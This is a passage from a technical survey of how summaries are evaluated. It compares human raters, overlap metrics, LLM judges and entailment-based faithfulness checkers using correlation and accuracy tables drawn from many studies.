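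The raters also disagree with each other. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Among experts, it was 0.80 on consistency, 0.59 on fluency and only 0.40 on relevance. Among crowd workers, it was about 0.5 on every criterion. Between the two groups it never exceeded 0.25, so they seem to have rated different things. The native speakers who marked short answers for Libovický and colleagues agreed much more closely.

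A third difficulty is that an article has many good summaries. SummEval has eleven human-written summaries per article, and *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored each of them against the others. The average ROUGE-L was 28.5 out of 100. For a typical article, the human summaries' ROUGE-1 scores spanned about 35 points, while the systems' scores spanned at most 20. A low overlap score may therefore mean only that the writer made different choices from the reference writer.

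### G-Eval and its correlation of 0.514

G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced in 2023, rates summaries without comparing them to reference summaries. The user describes the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence. The LLM writes a list of steps for evaluating it, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order. The LLM then receives these steps in a second prompt, together with the article and the summary, and replies with a rating.

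The last step turns the rating into a decimal. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the tokens "1" to "5". G-Eval multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} p(s)\,s$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.1 to a rating of 2, 0.6 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 4, the score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. Another summary might have 0.6 on a 3 and 0.4 on a 4, which gives 3.4. The most probable rating is 3 for both, so without the weighting they would tie. Liu and colleagues could not see GPT-4's probabilities, so they sampled 20 replies per summary and averaged the ratings. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure when testing G-Eval on program code.

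In 2023, G-Eval with GPT-4 as the judge reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with SummEval's human ratings, higher than any earlier automatic score. If both sets of ratings followed a bell curve, this correlation would mean that the judge and the human raters put about 68% of pairs of summaries in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the benefit of such methods comes from having fewer ties. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate the SummEval summaries on several scales. Single ratings from 1 to 5 had an average Kendall correlation of 0.34 with the human ratings. Averaging ten sampled ratings raised this to 0.40, but a single rating from 1 to 10 gave 0.43. On a scale from 1 to 100, the correlation fell to 0.38. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave 90 and 95 far more often than 92 on that scale,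 and rarely gave scores below 60.

### Which summaries are hard to rate

A correlation with average human ratings doesn't show whether judges and people struggle with the same summaries. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied this with 17 open-weight judges of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. The judges rated every SummEval summary on all four criteria. Cong and colleagues then fitted a model from educational testing to the human ratings and, separately, to the judges' ratings:

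$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating}=c+1)}{P(\text{rating}=c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the strictness of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of scoring well on criterion $d$, and $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of moving from rating $c$ to the next. The fitted model predicts an average rating for each combination of summary, rater and criterion. If it predicts 3.8 and the rater gives 2, the error is 1.8. The *residual hardness* of a summary on a criterion is the average size of these errors over all raters.

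| Judges and human raters | Spearman correlation of quality | Spearman correlation of hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 judges, all 8 people | 0.371 | 0.089 |
| 7 largest judges, all 8 people | 0.408 | 0.039 |
| 7 largest judges, 3 experts | 0.688 | 0.092 |

The value in the quality column rises from 0.408 to 0.688 entirely because the crowd workers are left out. Random noise in the ratings can't explain why the first value is so low. Cong and colleagues report a reliability of 0.86 for the human quality estimates and 0.95 for the judges' estimates, so correcting for attenuation raises the Pearson correlation only from 0.37 to about 0.41. The crowd workers appear to differ systematically from the experts, and a judge's correlation on SummEval depends heavily on which group it is compared with.

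The hardness column is close to zero throughout, and Cong and colleagues conclude that judges and people find different cases hard. They called a case hard if its residual hardness was above the group's median. On consistency, 75% of cases were hard for the judges and 51% for people, while on coherence the figures were 35% and 57%. This difference would matter to anyone who wants to send only the difficult summaries to human reviewers.

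"Hard" may be too strong a word for what they measured, because the model gives each summary a single quality level for all four criteria. If a summary is well written but false, every rater may give it a 5 for fluency and a 1 for consistency without hesitation, and both ratings will be far from the prediction. The judges' high figure for consistency could therefore partly reflect ratings that were easy to give but differed from the summary's other ratings. Stureborg and colleagues saw something like this with GPT-4, which often gave low marks for consistency where people mostly gave 4 or 5.

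It is also unclear how high the correlation of hardness between judges and people could be, because three or eight ratings give a noisy estimate of an average error. Splitting the human raters into two groups and correlating hardness between the groups would give a ceiling. If that correlation were only 0.2, a value of 0.09 for the judges would be much less striking.

The cases that were easy for people and hard for judges follow some pattern. Cong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find them from features such as length and the number of digits. Given one such case and one other, it correctly told them apart 63% of the time, or 72% on relevance. This is better than chance but not good enough to decide which summaries need a human reviewer.

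### The same summary with another scale or on another run

Changing the numbers on a rating scale can alter a judge's correlation with human ratings, even if the number of steps stays the same. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had several models rate the coherence of SummEval summaries on four different five-point scales. The table gives the Spearman correlations with human ratings, which have margins of error between 0.02 and 0.06.

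| Scale | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.452 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.468 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.313 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.336 |

No scale is best for both models, apparently because each is biased toward particular digits. On the scale from 2 to 6, the Llama models gave mostly 4s, whatever the summary, while the smaller Qwen models gave mostly 2s. Models of the same family share these biases, so Fujinuma used contrastive decoding to reduce them. This method subtracts a multiple of a small model's log-probability for each rating from the large model's, which reduces the bias toward digits that both models favour. Averaged over the four scales, the correlation rose from 0.344 to 0.375 for Llama and from 0.392 to 0.438 for Qwen. A developer with some human ratings could also try several scales and keep the best one.

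When an LLM judge gives several ratings in one reply, the earlier ratings also seem to influence the later ones. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate all four criteria together and found a correlation of 0.98 between its coherence and consistency ratings, compared with 0.32 in the human ratings. The second rating therefore added little information to the first. Using a separate prompt for each criterion avoids this but costs more.

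An LLM judge's ratings can also change when the same prompt is run again. Stureborg and colleagues sampled GPT-4's ratings repeatedly and found that they agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.59, compared with 0.66 between different human raters. Haldar and Hockenmaier later ran three open judges three times each on SummEval. Two of them, Qwen 3 32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, were quite stable on coherence and consistency but very unstable on fluency. The instability on fluency may be partly due to the correction for chance, which is large if a judge gives nearly all summaries the same fluency rating.

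The same paper reports a test of whether repeated runs help with a simpler task, labelling summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off | Alpha between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% | 0.63 |
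| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% | 0.79 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier write that turning off sampling, which makes the verdicts repeatable, reduces accuracy. But accuracy is at most 0.7 points lower than in a single sampled run, and for each judge the difference is no larger than the standard deviation between runs. The main loss is the one to three points that a majority vote across runs adds.

### Fourteen metrics on seven collections

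SummEval covers only news, and only systems from before the era of LLMs. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 automatic metrics and several LLM judges with human ratings from seven collections, including SummEval. The table gives Kendall correlations for three of the metrics and the range for three single LLM judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B and Linkbricks 32B). "Accuracy" here means what SummEval calls "consistency".

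| Summaries of | Units compared | Criterion | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval) | systems | accuracy | −0.21 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.78 |
| News (SummEval) | systems | coherence | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.37 to 0.76 |
| Scientific papers | systems | accuracy | −0.61 | 0.39 | 0.52 | −0.12 to 0.34 |
| Government reports | systems | accuracy | 0.33 | −0.06 | −0.46 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
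| Government reports | systems | coverage | 0.03 | 0.55 | −0.46 | −0.31 to −0.06 |
| Patents | systems | accuracy | −0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Reddit posts | summaries | accuracy | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Reddit posts | summaries | coverage | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| News (XSum) | summaries | accuracy | −0.11 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | summaries | accuracy | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.51 to 0.63 |

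The second column is inferred from the significance levels and the spacing of the values. Each correlation in the upper rows is computed over a handful of systems, while each one in the lower rows is computed over hundreds or thousands of single summaries. This difference matters a lot, so ROUGE-L's 0.55 on SummEval and 0.24 on Reddit posts don't show that the metric works better on news.

The patent figures are the least reliable. Nguyen and colleagues collected summaries from six models, but the correlations fall in steps of 0.2, which is what five systems would produce. If five systems were ranked at random, the chance of a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction would be one in twelve. The paper's correlations of 1.00 for some LLM judges on patents are unreliable for the same reason.

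BLEU's correlation of −0.61 on scientific papers is harder to dismiss. It means that BLEU put about 53 of the 66 pairs formed by the twelve systems in the wrong order. Yet ROUGE also counts shared word sequences, and its correlations there are positive. One possible reason for the difference is BLEU's penalty for short texts, which multiplies the score by exp(1 − r/c) when the output's length c is less than the comparison text's length r. Nguyen and colleagues say they focus on evaluation without reference summaries, so the comparison text may have been the whole source. The papers are 28 times as long as their summaries, so the factor would then be about 2 × 10⁻¹², and a summary that was 10% longer would get a score about 13 times as high. BLEU would have measured little except length. But ROUGE should then rise with length too, so the opposite signs remain unexplained, and the −0.61 is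 weak evidence against word overlap in general.

The lower rows show more clearly how well the evaluators judge individual summaries. On the two news collections, LLM judges track accuracy far better than the overlap metrics do, but on Reddit posts they are only slightly better. ROUGE-L does better on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, perhaps because XSum summaries are single, freely worded sentences. Systems trained on CNN/DailyMail copy a lot from the article, and copied statements are usually correct.

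Nguyen and colleagues say the judges did poorly at rating how well summaries cover government reports because of the reports' length, which they put at 27,000 words. That number is almost certainly a count of characters. In the same table, SummEval's summaries average 343 words, but Casola and colleagues count only 43 tokens and 226 characters for the human-written ones. The reports would then have about 4,500 words, which these judges can easily read. The judges more likely failed because they are small and because checking coverage means deciding which of a report's many points are important.

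The paper presents its results as evidence about LLM-generated summaries, but most of the summaries come from older models. The only instruction-following LLM it names as a summariser is GPT-3.5, which wrote some of the patent summaries.

### Preferred summaries with lower ROUGE scores

The first sign that overlap metrics might fail on newer models came with GPT-3. In 2022 Goyal, Li and Durrett compared its news summaries with those of earlier models trained on the datasets' own reference summaries. According to Nguyen and colleagues, people clearly preferred the GPT-3 summaries, although these had significantly lower ROUGE scores. GPT-3 worked only from a prompt, whereas the older models had learned the length, style and typical wording of the references, which raises overlap whether or not readers like the result.

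The references were part of the problem. Some of the CNN/DailyMail highlights used as references mention facts that are not in the article. Casola and colleagues scored the original references against SummEval's ten crowd-written summaries, as if a system had written them. The overlap metrics scored the original references below every system's summaries in all cases but one.

They also tested how much system rankings depend on the choice of reference summary. They randomly drew one human summary for each article, ranked 20 systems by their scores against these summaries, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average Kendall correlation between two such rankings and the share of system pairs whose order would differ between them.

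| Metric | Correlation between rankings | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 31% |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 25% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 19% |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 12% |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 11% |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 7% |

Two researchers who used ROUGE-1 to evaluate the same 20 systems on the same articles, but with different references, would disagree about which system is better in about 47 of the 190 pairs. More references help, but the usual form of ROUGE, which keeps the highest score across references, needs five to ten to become as stable as BERTScore is with one. Most datasets have only one. Even so, Casola and colleagues found that 79% of the summarisation papers at three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 used ROUGE. BLEURT is stable, but that doesn't show that it measures summary quality well.

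Casola and colleagues then collected ratings for newer summaries. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two smaller models each wrote a one-sentence summary of each of 48 documents from 12 genres. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated these and five human-written summaries per document, without knowing who had written them. Across the four criteria, average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.82 for the models' summaries and from 4.22 to 4.70 for the human ones. The ratings therefore gave no clear reason to prefer the human summaries.

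Reference-based metrics correlated weakly or not at all with the human ratings of these summaries, and less than they had on SummEval. Adding references no longer improved the correlations. This is partly because nearly all the summaries were good, which restricted the range of the ratings. Scoring an output by its similarity to a human summary is also no longer justified once the output is just as good.

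These summaries date from 2024, and none of the studies discussed here includes human ratings of summaries by a 2026 model. Stronger models probably narrow the range of quality further, so correlations across single summaries would be even lower. It is unknown whether LLM judges would still outperform the metrics, but expert ratings of a few hundred summaries by current models would do much to answer this.

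### Do judges favour summaries written by models?

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how LLM judges choose between a human-written summary and a model-written one. To reduce the effect of length, they used 562 articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum whose human summaries had 95 to 105 words, and told the summarising models to write about 100 words. Nine judges with 1 to 12 billion parameters compared each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge made it both times.

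The judges rarely chose the human summary. For all but the smallest judge, the preference for the model-written summary grew as its word overlap with the human one fell. The preference held even for summaries by a model with one billion parameters. When the two summaries were similar, the judges mostly chose by position, picking either the first or the last.

Fang and colleagues call this a bias, but they didn't have people compare the pairs. The judges may often have been right, because people preferred GPT-3's summaries in 2022 and many CNN/DailyMail references are poor. Poor references could even produce the pattern, since if a human summary consists largely of facts that aren't in the article, any decent model-written summary will share few words with it and a fair judge will prefer the model's version. Asking people to compare a few hundred pairs with low overlap would distinguish between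 the two explanations.

Other evidence also points to a real bias. Stureborg and colleagues measured the *perplexity* of SummEval summaries, which is low when a language model can easily predict the wording. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.2, and those it rated 5 had an average of 5.3. For the experts' ratings, the average fell only from 6.8 to 6.4. GPT-4 therefore rewarded predictable wording more than people did. Since models tend to write predictable text, this would favour model-written summaries even where readers see no difference in quality.

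### Six domains, two languages and no best judge

Raters disagree partly because criteria such as relevance are vague, and one remedy is to ask narrower questions instead. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people checked each sentence of a summary for factual errors and checked whether the summary contained each item on a list of key facts. These checks give three percentages: *faithfulness* (the share of sentences without errors), *completeness* (the share of key facts that appear) and *conciseness* (the share of sentences that contain a key fact).

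The benchmark has 25 documents from each of six domains: news, medical papers, government reports, booking conversations, meetings and interviews. Eight models summarised them in English and seven in Chinese, which gave 2,250 summaries. Four LLMs then scored the summaries on the same three measures. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human percentages.

| Judge | Faithfulness (English / Chinese) | Completeness (English / Chinese) | Conciseness (English / Chinese) |
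|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 / 0.41 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.55 |

No judge leads on every criterion. Some gaps are too small to matter, such as 0.62 against 0.60 for conciseness in English. But Qwen leads on faithfulness in both languages, and it goes from last on completeness in English to first in Chinese, so someone who picked a judge for completeness by its English results would not have picked the best one for Chinese.

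These correlations are probably too high because they pool good and very bad summarisers. One of the eight models, mT5, had an average faithfulness of 12% in English, while the other seven averaged 85%. A judge can raise its correlation a lot just by giving mT5's unusable summaries low scores. Correlations computed only on the six LLMs' summaries would better indicate how well these judges would rate summaries by current models.

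The narrower questions helped people agree. Alpha was 0.79 for key facts, about twice the experts' 0.40 for relevance in SummEval. But the comparison favors the new method, because GPT-4o had listed the key facts and the annotators no longer had to decide what was important. They also saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B. Min and colleagues knew that such suggestions could mislead annotators. They had examined wrong human labels from an earlier benchmark, where annotators saw one suggested label, and 95% matched the suggestion. For factual errors, they therefore showed annotators arguments for and against each sentence, along with a tentative label. In a sample that two experts checked, balanced accuracy was 93%, compared with 80% for the earlier benchmark.

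### Code summaries, where some judges scored backwards

The judges did much worse on descriptions of program code. Wang and colleagues took 50 functions from public software projects and had three code models, drawn at random from a pool of twelve, describe what each function does. Two people rated the 150 descriptions from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.74. The researchers did the same for 150 translations of code into another programming language. The table shows how the evaluators' scores correlated with the average human rating.

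| Evaluator | Code translation | Code summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Prometheus 2 (trained as a judge) | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.33 | −0.18 |

GPT-4o judges translations well but is far behind ROUGE-L on summaries. The two lowest-ranked judges tended to give better summaries lower scores, though their negative correlations are small and only just significant (the threshold with 150 descriptions is about ±0.16). Three other judges had correlations between −0.04 and −0.16. None of these five judges would have been useful for picking the better summary.

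Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the code models explained the function step by step when they should have stated its purpose. People mark such explanations down, but a judge that checks whether the text is correct and detailed may well reward them, which would produce a negative correlation between its scores and human ratings. ROUGE-L penalises these explanations because they are long.

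The comparison also favours ROUGE-L because the human raters saw the reference summary and ROUGE-L compares texts with it, while the general-purpose judges saw only the code and the description. Wang and colleagues had also found many wrong references in the original dataset and replaced those examples, so ROUGE-L had better references than usual. Krumdick and colleagues found that a correct reference considerably improved judges' verdicts on finance questions. Running GPT-4o again with the reference in the prompt, and once more with an instruction to mark down step-by-step explanations, would show how much of the gap comes from missing information and how much from a preference for detail.

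## Checking with entailment models whether a summary is faithful to its source

A summary is *faithful* if its source supports every statement in it. Checking this is a narrower task than judging the summary's overall quality, and entailment models seem well suited to it. An entailment model estimates how likely a hypothesis is to follow from a premise ("entailment"), contradict it ("contradiction"), or do neither ("neutral"). If the source article is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis, a faithful summary should get "entailment". Both other labels count as errors, because a summary shouldn't add facts that the article lacks, even true ones. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful.

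### Five models that accepted a house built for inspection

By 2019 the best entailment models were close to human accuracy on their usual test sets, which are mostly sentence pairs. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tried them on news summaries. Crowd workers first checked 100 summaries from each of three systems and found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of them. The system with the fewest errors had the lowest ROUGE scores.

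A summarising system considers many candidate summaries before it outputs one, so an entailment model could pick the most faithful candidate. Falke and colleagues scored a candidate $S$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ against an article $D$ by

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

where $N(d, s_j)$ is the probability that article sentence $d$ entails summary sentence $s_j$. The formula takes the maximum over the article because one supporting sentence is enough, and the average over the summary because every sentence in it needs support.

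The table gives two error rates for each model. The first is how often the model ranked an incorrect summary highest, measured on 107 articles with both correct and incorrect candidates. The second is how often the model failed to prefer the correct summary sentence, measured on 373 article sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence.

| Ranking by | Incorrect summary on top | Sentence pairs misordered |
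|---|---|---|
| Summariser's own order | 42.1% | |
| Chance | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| SSE | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| People | | 16.1% |

Of the five entailment models, only BERT, the strongest on ordinary entailment tests, helped much. Falke and colleagues didn't yet have BERT when they ran their final test on new articles, so they used ESIM. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, because ESIM replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct ones with incorrect ones. A difference of three could easily be chance, so the test shows neither benefit nor harm.

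A sentence in one article describes a house "built for former australian prime minister malcolm fraser and his wife tamie", which opened for inspection a day after Fraser's death. A summariser wrote that the home "was built for inspection", and all five entailment models gave this false claim an entailment probability of at least 96%. Nearly all the claim's words appear in the source in the same order, and Falke and colleagues suggest that entailment models rely on such overlap.

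### Comparing sentence with sentence

In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attribute the earlier failures to text length, because models trained on pairs of sentences were being applied to whole articles. They instead compare each article sentence with each summary sentence. Their example arranges the results for a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary in a table, where each row gives the probabilities that the article sentences entail one summary sentence.

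| Summary sentence | Article sentence 1 | Article sentence 2 | Article sentence 3 | Article sentence 4 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The article's second sentence supports the summary's first, and the article's third supports the summary's second. Nothing in the article supports the summary's last sentence, which is wrong. The summary's score is 0.67, the average of the three highest values in the last column. The same model scored the summary 0.91 when given the whole article and summary at once.

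Averaging sentence scores can hide a false statement in a longer summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a false one scores 0.04, the average is still 0.89. Using the lowest score instead would avoid this, but then a single misjudged sentence would fail a faithful summary.

A second version of SummaC replaces the maximum with a small trained layer, so that a single extreme score matters less. For each summary sentence, it counts how many article sentences fall into each of 50 score bands and multiplies each count by a learned weight.

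Laban and colleagues tested both versions on six collections of summaries that people had checked for errors. They report balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%. The simple version reached 72.1% and the trained one 74.4%, compared with 61.3% for an entailment model that processed whole texts. But that model was also trained on different data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of length. Another of their experiments does isolate it, using the simple version throughout with two sets of training data: MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and MNLI plus VitaminC, which contains nearly identical passages, only one of which supports a given claim.

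| Texts compared | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article, whole summary | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole article, each summary sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Each article sentence, whole summary | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| Each article sentence, each summary sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting both the article and the summary into sentences adds 14 points with MNLI alone but nothing with VitaminC, although the trained layer gains another two points from the split texts. Splitting only the article is a bad idea with the better-trained model, because a single article sentence rarely supports a whole summary.

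The models and their training data are a better explanation for the poor results in 2019 than text length, because Falke and colleagues already compared sentence with sentence, using the same formula as the simple version of SummaC. Decomposable attention, the worst of the five models in 2019, reached only 56.9% when Laban and colleagues used it inside SummaC. Newer models also did better on the original 373 sentence pairs. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (2020) reports clearly higher accuracy after training on deliberately difficult examples, and the model in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) came close to human performance.

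### LLM judges and a small model trained on missing sentences

At first, LLM judges did not look like a better solution. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023) had three LLMs rate the faithfulness of news summaries from 1 to 5, without explaining their ratings. They then compared the ratings with human error labels, using partial correlations to control for differences between datasets and between summarising systems. The partial Pearson correlations were −0.09 for PaLM-2, 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and 0.09 for GPT-4.

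Some of the detailed results are odd. For errors in the circumstances of an event, such as its time or place, GPT-3.5 had, for example, a Spearman correlation of 0.37 but a Pearson correlation of 0.03. The two rarely differ this much when ratings have only five steps, so the calculation may be wrong. The prompt may also have contributed, because its only worked example had a rating of 5.

A year later GPT-4 did far better on a related task. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) combined ten datasets into a collection called LLM-AggreFact. In each dataset, people had marked whether a document supports a claim, usually one sentence from a summary or an answer. GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of 75.3%. If half of the claims were supported and errors were equally common in both directions, that would be a correlation of about 0.5 with the human labels. This time GPT-4 gave yes-or-no verdicts,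 mostly on single sentences, and the study did not subtract the differences between systems. These changes probably explain more of the improvement than progress in the models, since both studies used versions of GPT-4.

Tang and colleagues mainly wanted to replace GPT-4 with something cheaper. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking a response with GPT-4 can easily cost ten times as much as writing it. They therefore had GPT-4 write training examples for a small model. GPT-3.5 first splits a claim into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that imply it only when combined. For the fact that a mayor is older than a governor, the sentences could be "The mayor is 61" and "The governor has just turned 50". GPT-4 then writes one document that includes all the sentences and another that leaves one out. The first document supports the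 claim and the second usually doesn't, but they share most of their content, so a small model can't learn to tell them apart by word overlap alone.

A second method deletes sentences from real documents. Together, the two methods produced 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 difficult entailment pairs.

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost for 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
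| SummaC, simple version | 60 million | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | not public | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 75.3% | $107 |

AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples, more than a hundred times as many as MiniCheck, so the kind of example seems to matter more than the number.

Small checkers and LLM judges still perform about equally well. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the leaderboard as of 15 November 2026. The top five places are held by "decision models", which output probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, with averages from 78.5% to 79.5%. The best, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and comes from the company that made a larger successor to MiniCheck. A general-purpose frontier model scored 79.6% on a sample of 2,992 claims. The GauntletScore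 system, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, combines that frontier model with two decision models and scored 79.5% on the full test set.

Progress on summaries has been slow. On the leaderboard's original ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, three points above GPT-4's average in 2024. On the four of these that consist of summaries, the average rose only from 73.6% to 75.5%. The leaderboard now includes an eleventh dataset, so its overall averages aren't directly comparable with those of 2024.

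### Whole summaries or single claims

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers on four collections of summaries, checking each summary both claim by claim and as a whole. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the collections. For the two LLM judges, the last column shows the result from the better of two prompts.

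| Checker | Parameters | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 355 million | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o | not public | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini | not public | 72.1% | 76.2% |

Most of the small models did better when summaries were split, though AlignScore's smallest version did slightly worse. The strongest judges did better with whole summaries. Tang and colleagues had similarly found that splitting sentences into single facts changed GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered their best model's accuracy by 1.4, at two to four times the cost.

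Splitting a summary into claims can hurt because false alarms add up. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of supported claims and passes a summary only if it accepts every claim. If the errors are independent, a faithful summary with ten claims passes only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Splitting may still help a weak model, which would otherwise miss one wrong detail among several correct sentences. A stronger model misses fewer such details, so splitting helps it less.

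The source can also be split into chunks that are too small. A claim that combines the start of a report with its end then has no single chunk to support it. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, ran Bespoke-MiniCheck on whole documents and then on chunks of about 500 words. When the words of a claim were spread over several chunks, chunking changed the verdict from "supported" to "unsupported" for more than 10% of claims in 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the opposite direction stayed below 5%.

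### Summaries that checkers disagree about

Many of the older test summaries came from systems that made cruder mistakes than LLMs do. Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from summaries by ten LLMs in eight model families, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose the passages on which existing checkers disagreed most, and human annotators marked each suspicious phrase in 660 summaries. The twelve checkers they tested had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%.

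This selection partly explains the results near 50%. If two checkers give opposite verdicts on every summary, their accuracies must add up to 100%, however accurate they are on other summaries. But three versions of MiniCheck, which were not used to select the summaries, also reached only 50% to 55%. FaithBench therefore shows that there are summaries on which nearly all checkers of 2024 failed, but not how common such summaries are.

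Human annotators also found these summaries hard to judge. They could label an unsupported phrase "unwanted", "benign" (true and acceptable to a reader) or "questionable". Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 for telling unwanted from fully consistent summaries, 0.68 when benign cases counted as consistent, and 0.58 with questionable cases as a third class. These figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements, and agreement before the discussion was sometimes as low as 0.

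On FaithBench, o3-mini reached 68.8% when Tamber and colleagues left out the benign and questionable cases. They raised this to 84.0% with FaithJudge, which shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article along with their human annotations. The judge still passed 74 of 396 unwanted summaries and rejected 27 of 203 consistent ones. It may learn from the examples both which details of an article are easy to get wrong and how strict the annotators were, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The method suits comparing new models on a fixed set of test articles, but it can't help with an article that nobody has annotated.

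### A wrong detail in copied text

The errors that checkers miss today resemble the one about Fraser's house. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by how many of their word pairs also occur in the source. In summaries and long answers, the five checkers they tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. The checkers also rejected many supported claims that were heavily paraphrased. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) links many missed errors to high word overlap and to differences in length between the texts being compared.

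Hobbs and Hinson's results show how many errors still get through in 2026.

| Source of the claims | Unsupported claims | Caught by one decision model | Caught by GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 57 | 37% | 58% |
| Interview summaries | 172 | 47% | 58% |
| Meeting summaries | 150 | 65% | 73% |
| XSum summaries | 273 | 75% | 85% |

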